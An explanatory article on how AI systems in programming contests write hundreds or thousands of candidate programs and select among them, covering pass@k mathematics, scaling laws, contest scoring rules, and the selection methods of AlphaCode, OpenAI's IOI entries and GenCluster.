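# Best-of-many sampling in programming contests: how AI systems win by writing and testing hundreds or thousands of programs

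## Programming contests and the idea of sampling many programs

In competitive programming, contestants have a fixed time to write computer programs that solve written problems. A judging server runs each program on test inputs and awards points automatically. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these programs much faster than people do. In best-of-many sampling, a model uses this speed to write hundreds or thousands of programs for one problem. Other software tests them, and only the best go to the judge.

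Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) argued in *ALE-Bench* that writing and testing many programs helps AI most in short contests. ALE-Bench is a collection of 40 past optimisation problems from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests. The AI systems they tested typically did better on problems from four-hour contests than on problems from contests of one or two weeks, though the systems had at most four hours for either kind. The researchers reasoned that a person might explore only a few approaches in a short contest, while a model can write and test a great many and may win "through sheer volume". In their experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs in a four-hour run. ALE-Agent, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote about 1,000. The researchers added that matching the more sophisticated solutions people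 devise in long contests remained a greater challenge for AI.

Sakana AI's announcement, *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, estimates that people revise their programs "a dozen times at most" in four hours. That is at most one revision every twenty minutes, compared with about one program every two and a half minutes for o4-mini-high and one every fourteen seconds for ALE-Agent. The estimate for people is plausible, since half of ALE-Bench's authors work at AtCoder and know how its contestants behave, but neither publication reports a count. The counts are also not directly comparable, because a person may spend fifteen minutes working out why the last version fell short before revising it, while a model's consecutive programs may differ very little.

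A *candidate* is one complete program that a model writes as a possible contest entry. In *parallel sampling*, the model receives the same problem statement many times and writes a new candidate each time without seeing its earlier ones. The candidates differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In *revision*, the model receives an earlier candidate with its test results and is asked to write a better one. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that sends the requests, runs the programs and controls the next step. The *selector* determines which candidates to submit. It can be a set of tests, a method of grouping programs that behave alike, a second model that judges the candidates, or a measured score.

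The 100-odd programs from o4-mini-high formed a single chain of revisions. The scaffold ran each program on 50 test inputs, returned the results to the model and asked for an improvement. At the end, the selector took the valid program with the highest total score. ALE-Agent developed many such chains in parallel.

### Contests with correct answers

A contest's rules strongly affect what a scaffold can gain from its candidate programs, and programming contests come in two types. In an exact-solution contest, every problem has correct answers, and a program either produces them within the time and memory limits or fails.

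Suppose a problem gives a list of whole numbers, some negative, and asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of the list. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 5, from the last three numbers. A simple program adds up every stretch from scratch. That works for 300 numbers but takes far too long for a million, where the contestant needs a program that finds the answer in a single pass. The problem setters can reward both programs by dividing the task into subtasks, say 20 points for lists of up to 300 numbers, 30 for lists of up to 5,000 and 50 for lists of up to a million.

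The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary-school students, uses subtasks of this sort. Under its 2026 rules, contestants get three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day and a maximum of 100 points per task. The test inputs stay hidden. A program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test in that subtask, so a program with one wrong output usually earns no points for the subtask. However, the IOI keeps a contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the rules, a contestant's first program earns 30 points on one subtask and 10 on the other, and a second program earns 0 and 40. The contestant's final score is 70, although each program earned only 40 in total.

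This rule favours anyone with many different programs, since a program that handles only the small lists still adds its points to the total. At the IOI, a contestant may make at most 50 submissions per task, and no more than one a minute until the last 15 minutes. Someone who revises a program a dozen times stays well under the limit, but a scaffold with 1,000 candidates has to discard at least 950 of them without the judge's help. Feedback is limited to the score for each subtask and, where a subtask is not fully solved, the kind of failure on one test, such as a wrong output or a timeout. The rules also forbid using this feedback to extract the test data and tailor a program to it.

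The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) handles wrong entries differently. Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and the judges accept or reject each entry, with no partial credit. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) give the example of a team that solves one problem an hour into the contest and another two hours in, for a total of 180 minutes. Every rejected entry on a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes, so two failed attempts at the second problem would bring that total to 220. Entries that do not compile add no time, and neither do failures on a problem that the team never solves.

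This penalty does little to limit a system that guesses a lot. Thirty wrong submissions before a correct one add 600 minutes, twice the length of the contest, but the problem still counts as solved and the team still ranks above every team that solved fewer. The penalty only affects the ranking of teams that have solved the same number of problems, but such ties are common enough at the top of the table for it to matter.

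### Contests ranked by score

In a score-based contest, nobody knows the best possible answer, and contestants compete to find a better answer than their rivals. The AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) is one of the largest such series, with around 1,000 participants in a typical contest. Its sixth edition, AHC006, posed a delivery problem. A courier starts at an office in the middle of a square city and has 1,000 orders to choose from, each with a restaurant and a destination. The program must pick exactly 50 orders and plan a route that visits each restaurant before the matching destination and ends back at the office. The program has two seconds per input.

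For a route of length T, the program earns 100,000,000 / (1,000 + T) points, rounded to a whole number. A route of length 5,000 earns 16,667 points, and one of length 4,000 earns 20,000. The judge adds up the points over 100 inputs and gives zero if the program fails on any of them. Almost any valid program scores something and can still be improved, so a contestant can keep raising the score until time runs out.

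AHCs last either about four hours or one to two weeks. AHC060, which AtCoder held in February 2026, lasted four hours, and AHC051, held in August 2025, lasted ten days. According to Imajuku and colleagues, standard techniques such as simulated annealing are sometimes enough for short contests, while success in long ones more often depends on a deeper process of repeated experiment. In simulated annealing, a program makes small random changes to a solution, keeps the ones that help and occasionally accepts a harmful one to avoid getting stuck.

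AtCoder also supplies a generator that produces new inputs from a random seed. The official test inputs come from the same generator, so contestants can test a program on as many realistic inputs as their computers can handle without submitting it. In an AHC, the contestant or the scaffold can use the scoring formula to see which of two programs did better on a given input. Exact-solution contests offer no equivalent, because a contestant can easily invent an input but often can't be sure of the correct output.

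During the contest, AtCoder runs each submission on 50 to 300 hidden inputs and shows the score immediately. Those scores decide the final ranking in short contests, but in long contests AtCoder decides it afterwards by running the programs on a separate, larger hidden set. The rules for AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, a two-day championship with an exhibition match against an OpenAI agent, follow the long-contest format. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and the final tests covered only the last submission that compiled. An entrant with many programs therefore had to choose one before seeing how any of them did on the final inputs.

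AtCoder has treated AI use that relies on heavy computation as a threat to its contests. Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, which took effect with AHC049 in 2025, objected to uses of AI in which results are "driven primarily by computational resources". In its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs*, from the summer of 2026, AtCoder observed that some paid AI services can now take a problem statement and devise, write, run and improve a solution by themselves for long periods, so contestants' own ideas matter less to the result. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* banned generative AI from short contests from 29 August 2026, with exceptions such as code completion. For long contests, the company plans one division for people alone and another in which it expects contestants to use AI.

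### From rank to performance

Raw scores from different problems have no common unit: 20,000 points on a delivery route mean nothing in a scheduling problem. AtCoder therefore converts each contestant's rank into a number called *performance*, which usually lies between 0 and 3500. The method resembles the Elo system for chess ratings. It starts from a strength value A for every participant, an average of past performances that gives recent contests more weight. The performance of the contestant who finished in place r is the number X that solves

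Σ 1 / (1 + 6^((X − A) / 400)) = r − 0.5

where the sum runs over all rated participants. ACGO, a Chinese programming site that modelled its own ratings on AtCoder's, sets out the formula, and keymoon, in *ac-predictor-en*, solves the same equation to predict AtCoder performances while a contest is still running.

Each term in the sum is the estimated probability that a participant of strength A finishes ahead of someone of strength X. A gap of 400 points means odds of six to one. The sum is the number of people a contestant of strength X should expect to finish behind, plus an extra half because the contestant is also in the list. Solving for X gives the strength at which a player would be expected to get this rank. The equation can't be solved algebraically, so the software tries a value, checks whether the expected rank is too high or too low, and halves the interval, repeating until it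 closes in on X. *When Elo Lies* (2026) describes how Codeforces, another large contest site, also uses binary search to match ratings to ranks.

In a simplified case where 1,000 people take part and all have a strength of exactly 1000, the formula gives a performance of about 1000 for 500th place, 1490 for 100th, 2040 for 10th and 2700 for first. Moving from 100th to 10th raises performance by roughly as much as moving from 500th to 100th. Real fields contain some very strong players, which raises the values for the top places.

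AtCoder's scale is colour-coded in steps of 400 points, from grey below 400 to red at 2800 and above. In the ALE-Bench data, humans averaged 1260 and reached 2000 in only 8.5% of their results. To place an AI system on the same scale, Imajuku and colleagues ran its program on the contest's tests, found the rank its score would have earned among the original contestants, and gave it the performance value for that rank.

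Performance measures a contestant's result in one contest, while AtCoder's *rating* combines performances over time. In 2025, AtCoder gave short contests half the weight of long ones because it planned twice as many of them (*AHC's New Rating System*). High results raise a rating more than low ones lower it, which makes a system with uneven results look better than it is. With its chain of revisions, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2104, inside the top 12% of AtCoder's active users, but its average performance of 1520 was only in the top 22.3%. Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI by average performance.

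### What volume needs in order to pay

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is correct on some exact-solution problem. A batch of 1,000 then contains about ten correct programs, and the probability that it contains at least one (pass@k, for a batch of k) is almost 100%. But an entry picked at random from that batch has only a 1% chance of being correct, the same as if the model had written a single program. Fifty random entries, the most that the IOI allows, would include a correct one about 40% of the time, and only the selector can improve on that. If the problem needs an idea that the model never produces, no candidate is correct and the selector cannot help. Testing also takes time. With 100 inputs at two seconds each, as in the delivery problem, 1,000 candidates can need up to 200,000 seconds of computing, or about 56 hours on one processor. At that maximum, testing them all within a four-hour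 contest requires at least 14 processors.

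## How the best result grows with the number of attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of writing a correct program each time it tries a problem, and suppose its attempts are independent, as they are in parallel sampling. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p. All k candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hard problem with p = 0.001, the model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. The chance of at least one correct program is about 10% with 100 candidates, 63% with 1,000, and 99% with 5,000. A batch of 1,000 contains one correct program on average, but some batches contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

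While k times p is well below 1, pass@k is close to kp, so doubling the number of candidates almost doubles the chance of success. After that, the gains tail off. A 50% chance of success takes about 0.7/p candidates (693 in this example), and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. As a rough guide, k candidates give a reasonable chance of solving problems on which p is about 1/k or higher. On hard problems, a model that is ten times as likely to write a correct program needs a tenth as many candidates for the same chance of success.

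If p = 0, pass@k is 0 no matter how large k is. An experiment can't distinguish this case from a very small p. A model with p = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row, and at p = 0.0003 the chance is still 5%. The difference may not matter much in a contest, since a p of 0.00001 gives only a 1% chance of success with 1,000 candidates.

The formula does not cover revision, where each candidate depends on earlier ones and p changes along the way.

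### Estimating pass@k from a sample

The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to draw 100 candidates for each problem and count the problems with at least one correct program, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew extra candidates and made use of them all. Their paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. For each problem they drew n = 200 candidates, counted the number c that were correct and calculated

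pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no correct program. If one program in 1,000 is correct, for example, a random batch of 100 includes it 10% of the time, and the formula gives exactly 10%. The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the experiment its average equals the true pass@k. The researchers averaged it over 164 short Python exercises that they had written themselves. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one candidate each and 70.2% with 100.

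Chen and colleagues warn that estimating p as c/n and putting that into the first formula gives a biased answer, and that the bias can be large. Suppose the true p is 0.01 and a researcher draws 100 candidates to estimate pass@100, which is really 63%. In 37% of such experiments no candidate is correct, and the estimate is 0, which is 63 points too low. When two candidates are correct, the estimate is 87%, only 24 points too high. Because pass@k rises steeply with p at first and then flattens, the overestimates don't offset the underestimates, and the estimate averages 47%.

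Averaging p over many problems before applying the formula causes the opposite error, an overestimate, because of the same flattening. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With two attempts per problem it still solves half of them, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula gives 75%. Predicting how much a thousand attempts will help therefore requires knowing how p varies from problem to problem, not just a benchmark's average success rate.

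### The Large Language Monkeys experiments

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of making up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They used the term *coverage* for the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. Coverage equals pass@k averaged over the problems.

The researchers used five sets of problems. They took 128 school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 128 harder competition problems from MATH. The third set had 130 problems that required mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The fourth, CodeContests, contains competitive programming problems with hidden tests, and the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, contains real faults in open-source software that a model must repair. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem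 in the first four sets. A DeepSeek model made 250 attempts at each software fault.

Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose on all five tasks. The DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best published single-attempt system fixed 43%. With enough attempts, all three models beat the single-attempt result of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Some of the sharpest gains came from very weak models. Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests over 10,000 attempts, and Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

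The maths results may overstate the ability of the weakest models, because the graders checked only the final answer and a model can guess a small whole number. The researchers read 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems by the smaller Llama model and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, but they did not report a similar check on Pythia. Guessing a program that passes a full set of hidden tests is much harder, and all eight Pythia models in the study scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

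CodeContests is the benchmark closest to a real programming contest, and even the larger Llama model left most of its problems unsolved. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed the model's 10,000 attempts at each of 140 problems and found no correct program for 87 of them. By their figures, coverage rose from about 16% with 16 attempts to 29% with 1,000 and 38% (53 problems) with 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts added seven to nine percentage points. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests on the Python solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of the 122 problems that had them.

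With the same amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model could make many more attempts than the 70-billion-parameter one. It therefore solved more of the maths problems at least once, but on CodeContests the larger model almost always did better. The smaller model's chance of solving many of the CodeContests problems in a single attempt was presumably too low for the extra attempts to make up for it.

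Brown and colleagues also looked for a formula that would fit the curves. They found that coverage c often follows

ln c ≈ a k^b

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. They called this an exponentiated power law. It fitted most of the curves well, but not the smaller Llama model's results on the Lean proofs.

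### Why the average improves so slowly

This pattern seems odd at first sight, because the chance of total failure on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, so each extra batch of attempts cuts it by the same factor. A power law is much slower, because each further cut by that factor takes a larger batch than the last. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found both patterns in the results of Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. Success on each problem improved exponentially with k, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

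They attribute this to the enormous differences in difficulty between problems. For example, if a model has p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 on four problems, its average coverage is 19% with 10 candidates per problem, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. The chance of solving each problem goes from near 0 to near 1 over roughly a hundredfold increase in k. Because this happens for one problem after another, the average rises by about the same amount each time k grows tenfold.

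With many problems, the number of very hard ones determines the shape of the curve. Suppose that near zero the density of problems with success probability p is C p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. (A smaller b means that more of the problems are extremely hard.) For large k, the failure probability (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the average share of failures is approximately

∫ e^(−kp) C p^(b − 1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

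The substitution z = kp gives the right-hand side, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows. The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant for any given b, so the sum of many exponential curves is a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the very hard problems are distributed this way.

In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1, and the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). That is about 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. On a single problem with p = 0.5, by contrast, the chance of failure falls to 0.1% after only 10 attempts. Progress is much slower when b is smaller. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that halving the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, whatever the starting point. At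 b = 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as many attempts.

Failures don't always follow a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if extremely hard problems are rare enough, failures fall faster than any power of k. If a model has p = 0 on some share of the problems, coverage levels off below 100%, as Bay and Yearick also show. The 87 unsolved CodeContests problems could have p = 0, or a p too small for 10,000 attempts to produce a solution.

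These curves show averages over a hundred or more problems, while a contest such as the IOI sets six. A scaffold that already writes 1,000 candidates per problem will benefit from writing 10,000 mainly if one of those six has a p between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. As the number of attempts grows, the average score on a benchmark can therefore rise smoothly while the score in a single contest stays flat for long stretches and then jumps.

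### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Drawing 10,000 candidates per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers often extrapolate from fewer. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found serious flaws in the usual method, which plots coverage against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. The points all come from the same candidates, so their errors are not independent, and some points are much noisier than others. The straight line also assumes a power law, which may hold only at values of k beyond those in the data. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%.

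Their replacement fits the spread of p directly. It assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and picks the curve that best fits the number of correct attempts on each problem. It also spends more of the sampling budget on problems the model has rarely solved, because results at large k depend on the hard problems. This method's estimates were the most accurate when compared with results from the full 10,000 attempts on datasets including CodeContests and MATH.

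Singh and Singh showed in September 2026 that such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve. Even with an unlimited number of problems, n attempts per problem are generally not enough to determine pass@k for any k above n, because different spreads of p can produce the same counts of correct attempts but different values of pass@k. For the larger Llama model on MATH, 16 attempts per problem would only place the failure rate after 1,000 attempts between 0.003% and 7.6%. The full 10,000 attempts implied a rate of 3.1%. On CodeContests, 16 attempts would only place coverage at 1,000 attempts between about 22% and 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the MATH range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%, and the CodeContests range narrowed to almost a single value.

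They also tested the beta-distribution forecast, fitted to 64 attempts per problem. It somewhat overestimated the failures on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, when the best estimate was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one problem. The model solved it in 13 of 10,000 attempts, but solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A smooth curve fitted to so many easy problems could not account for a single very hard one. This is a serious weakness for predicting contest results, because one hard problem can decide the ranking.

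### Score@k and partial credit

IOI tasks award points for subtasks, so a count of solved problems misses much of the score. *Score@k* is the number of points a system would earn if it could always pick the best of its k candidates for each part of a problem. It is the partial-credit counterpart of pass@k. Researchers can estimate it by drawing many random batches of k candidates from a larger pool and averaging the best scores.

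Samadi, Ficek and colleagues did this for the 2025 IOI in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). They split its six tasks into 39 subtasks and had four freely downloadable models write up to 5,000 candidates for each, or as many as 195,000 programs per model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well above the others and was the only model whose Score@5,000 was high enough for a gold medal. The order of the other models depended on k. With few candidates, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B beat the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but it gained less from additional ones. One would expect this if Qwen was better on the subtasks that both models could often solve, while gpt-oss-20b could occasionally solve more of the hard ones.

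Score@k assumes perfect selection and unlimited submissions, so it is an upper limit on what a system can score from a given set of candidates. Under the actual limit of 50 submissions per task, the team's system with gpt-oss-120b scored 332 out of 600 with 50 candidates per subtask. With 5,000 candidates per subtask, it scored 447, which was enough for gold. The gap between the system's score and Score@k widened as the number of candidates grew, because imperfect selection missed more of the good programs.

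### The best of many scores

In a score-based contest, the gain from making many attempts is how far the best candidate scores above the average one. Estimates commonly start by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its standard deviation (SD) measures the typical distance of a score from the mean, and about two-thirds of scores lie within one SD of the mean.

Let Φ(x) be the probability that one candidate scores below x, where x is measured in standard deviations (SDs) from the mean. The best of k independent candidates scores below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^k. Computing the average of this distribution numerically gives an expected best score of 1.54 SDs above the mean with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100, 3.24 with 1,000 and 3.85 with 10,000. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds almost one SD, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only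 0.6.

If a person has time to try three independent approaches to a problem, and their scores have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the expected best score is 0.85. Suppose a model's candidates for the same problem vary just as much, but their mean is 2 SDs lower. The model then needs about 270 independent candidates to match the person, because its best must be 2.85 SDs above its own mean. With 1,000 candidates, its expected best is 1.24, well above the person's 0.85, even though only about one candidate in 44 beats the person's average attempt.

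If the person finds better ideas, perhaps because the contest allows more time, and the mean of the three approaches rises by 1 SD, the model needs about 9,800 candidates instead of 270. If the mean rises by another SD, the model needs roughly 900,000. The number grows so fast because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so a modest improvement in a person's ideas can cancel the advantage of generating vastly more candidates.

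If the model's mean rises by 1 SD instead, it needs far fewer than 270 candidates. Greater variety in its scores also greatly reduces the number needed, provided the mean does not fall. If the model's scores had an SD of 1.5 instead of 1, it would need only 22 candidates to match the person's original three attempts.

### When candidates resemble one another

So far we have treated the model's candidates as independent draws from one distribution, but in practice they may share weaknesses or strengths. A model may make the same mistake about what makes a delivery route efficient in every program it writes for a routing problem. On another problem, all its programs may benefit from the same good idea.

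One way to represent this is to split each candidate's score into two random parts. All candidates for a problem share the first part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance (the square of the SD) over many problems. The second part differs between candidates and accounts for the remaining 1 − ρ. The scores of any two candidates for the same problem then have correlation ρ. Picking the best candidate improves only the individual part, since the shared part is the same for every candidate and averages zero over many problems. The individual part has an SD of √(1 − ρ), so the expected gain is multiplied by that factor.

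At ρ = 0.5, the gain from 1,000 candidates falls from 3.24 to 2.29 SDs, about the same as the gain from 56 independent candidates. The table applies this to the model from the example, whose mean is 2 SDs below the person's. For comparison, the person's expected best is 0.85.

| Candidates | Expected gain over the model's mean, ρ = 0 | Model's expected best, ρ = 0 | Model's expected best, ρ = 0.5 |
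|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | −0.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.51 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.85 | 0.72 |

The model needs about 20,000 candidates to match the person when the candidates are correlated, compared with 270 when they are independent.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but there is some evidence on correlation for right-or-wrong answers. Bay and Yearick analysed five separate runs in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between runs, and the correlation due to such changes was 0.0007. When they pooled attempts across problems, however, the correlation was 0.4, because some problems were much easier for the model than others. In the results from *Large Language Monkeys*, they found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 for the Llama models on GSM8K and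 MATH. Repeated attempts at one problem can therefore be statistically independent even though the model's strengths and weaknesses affect them all.

Bay and Yearick also give a formula for the "effective number" of correlated attempts, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a million attempts count as no more than two. The formula describes how precisely the attempts measure a model's average accuracy. It doesn't apply to the best of many scores, where 1,000 candidates at the same correlation are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

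### Where the bell curve misleads

Real contest scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and the best result depends mainly on the shape of the distribution's upper end. Programs that crash or break the rules score zero and form a lump at the bottom, but they barely lower the expected best score of a large batch. If 30% of 1,000 candidates fail this way, the expected best of the other 700 is only about 0.1 SD lower than if all 1,000 had worked.

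An upper limit on scores matters much more. No delivery route can be shorter than the shortest possible one, so scores crowd together as programs approach it. In the extreme case where scores are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the expected best of k candidates is k/(k + 1) of the way up, or 91% with 10 candidates and 99.9% with 1,000. The maximum is only 1.73 SDs above the mean, so a model whose mean was 2 SDs below a person's could never reach that person's average score, however many programs it wrote. Near the limit, though, the person may also lead by only a few points, and a good model can catch up because there is little room left to improve.

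Rare breakthroughs have the opposite effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 uses a much better algorithm and scores 6 SDs above the model's usual mean, while the rest follow the bell curve. The chance of finding at least one such program is the same as in the earlier right-or-wrong example with p = 0.001. With 1,000 candidates, the expected best rises from 3.24 to about 5.0 SDs above the mean. The normal formula would badly underestimate the benefit of generating more candidates, and a trial run of 100 would usually not reveal this because it would contain no such program.

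## Choosing what to submit when correct answers are hidden

In an exact-solution contest, a scaffold has to choose its submissions without seeing the tests that decide the score. The problem statement gives only a few example inputs with their answers. At the 2025 IOI, problems averaged six or seven subtasks, so a scaffold that wrote 5,000 candidates for each subtask had about 32,500 programs per problem and could submit only about one in every 650.

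### AlphaCode's filters and clusters

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first AI system to perform about as well as the median contestant on Codeforces. It wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted no more than 10. Its scaffold first ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that gave a wrong answer. This removed about 99% of the programs, but that could still leave 10,000, and a program can pass the examples and still be wrong. With a million candidates per problem, AlphaCode's largest model wrote at least one program that passed the examples for 92% of a set of validation problems. With 10 submissions per problem, the system solved only 34% of the same set.

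Many of the surviving programs were the same solution in different code, and submitting several copies of a wrong solution wastes submissions. DeepMind therefore trained a second model to write new test inputs. The scaffold ran the surviving programs on these inputs and clustered those whose outputs matched, which did not require knowing the right answers. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in many different ways. In tests with a smaller model, clustering made no measurable difference with 1,000 candidates per problem, but with a million it raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4%.

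Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini Pro. The system again wrote up to a million programs per problem. Discarding programs that failed the examples removed about 95%, which left an average of 50,000. The scaffold clustered these and kept the 10 largest clusters. Another version of Gemini, trained to estimate the probability that a program is correct, then picked one program from each. On 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and placed around the 85th percentile of contestants.

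AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 candidates per problem to match what AlphaCode did with a million. DeepMind had changed both the model that wrote the programs and the way the system chose among them, and its report does not separate the two effects. Selection may still have been limiting the system's score. When people working with AlphaCode 2 specified extra properties that a correct program should have, and the system filtered on those too, the score rose above the 90th percentile.

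### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 IOI

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It was a version of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the system chose its submissions. For each subtask, the system removed the other subtasks from the problem statement and generated 10,000 candidate programs. (The paper's account of the live contest gives 10,000 per problem.) The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and the system grouped the candidates by their outputs on 256 of these inputs.

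The scaffold then ranked the clusters. A program gained points from a learned scoring function and lost points for failing the public examples or the model-written tests. A cluster's score was the average score of its programs, minus a penalty for each time the scaffold had already submitted one of them. OpenAI set the size of these penalties by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier IOIs.

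o1-ioi's scaffold submitted programs for the hardest subtask first and rotated through the others. Once it had solved a subtask, it could use the solution to check programs for the harder subtasks that contained it. In the earlier example of finding the largest sum in a list, a program with full marks on lists of up to 300 numbers gives reliable answers for lists of that size. Any candidate for the million-number subtask that gives a different answer on one of those lists must be wrong, and the scaffold discarded such candidates without submitting them.

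o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, with no selection at all, the score was 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So the selector gained 57 points over random choice and left another 149 behind in the pool.

OpenAI tested the parts of the method separately on Codeforces problems, and the simplest part produced most of the gain. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised the rating to 2092, and the full method raised it to 2214.

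OpenAI's next model, o3, did much better at the IOI with a far simpler selector. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 problems after the contest. It drew 1,024 candidates per problem from the full statement and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, scoring 395.64 points. OpenAI attributes the improvement to checks that o3 learned to make while writing each program. The model often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. This catches many wrong programs before they enter the pool. The paper gives no score for 50 random picks from o3's candidates, so selecting by computation may have contributed little.

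### How GenCluster works

Samadi and colleagues used their GenCluster system with gpt-oss-120b to score 447 points on the 2025 IOI problems. GenCluster broadly resembles o1-ioi, but it replaces OpenAI's learned scoring function with a tournament in which the model compares programs in pairs.

The model writes 5,000 candidates for each subtask, and the scaffold discards those that do not compile. The model then writes 100 programs that generate random test inputs and 100 validators, which check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The scaffold keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators approve it, and continues until it has 100 inputs. The model makes mistakes in validators too, so a vote is safer than relying on one. Requiring all 100 to agree would let one faulty validator block every valid input.

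Next, the scaffold runs all the candidates on the 100 inputs and sorts them into clusters of programs whose outputs match on every input. It drops a cluster if its programs print nothing on at least one input, for example because they crash.

Each cluster's representative in the tournament is the program that the model reasoned about for longest. Each representative plays 10 matches against randomly chosen opponents. In a match, the model receives the problem statement and both programs, reasons about each program and picks the one it judges better. The scaffold shuffles the order of the two programs because models tend to favour one position. It then ranks the clusters by number of wins.

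The scaffold starts with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest. It submits one program from each cluster in order of rank, then goes through the clusters again with their next programs. Once a program earns full marks on the subtask, the scaffold moves on to another.

Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing from the same 5,000 candidates per subtask.

| How the scaffold chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
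|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| Longest reasoning | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314 |
| Tournament, random program represents each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament, ranked by the model's marks out of 10 | 441 |
| GenCluster | 447 |

GenCluster passed the gold threshold of 438 by less than 9 points in a single run, so a repeat could well fall short. The comparison between methods is much more robust, because the tournament scored over 130 points more than the best voting method.

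Random picks gain nothing from a larger pool, so the 300 points for random choice come from the model's submission allowance alone. GenCluster scored 332 points by selecting from just 50 candidates per subtask, a pool one hundredth the size of the one used for random choice.

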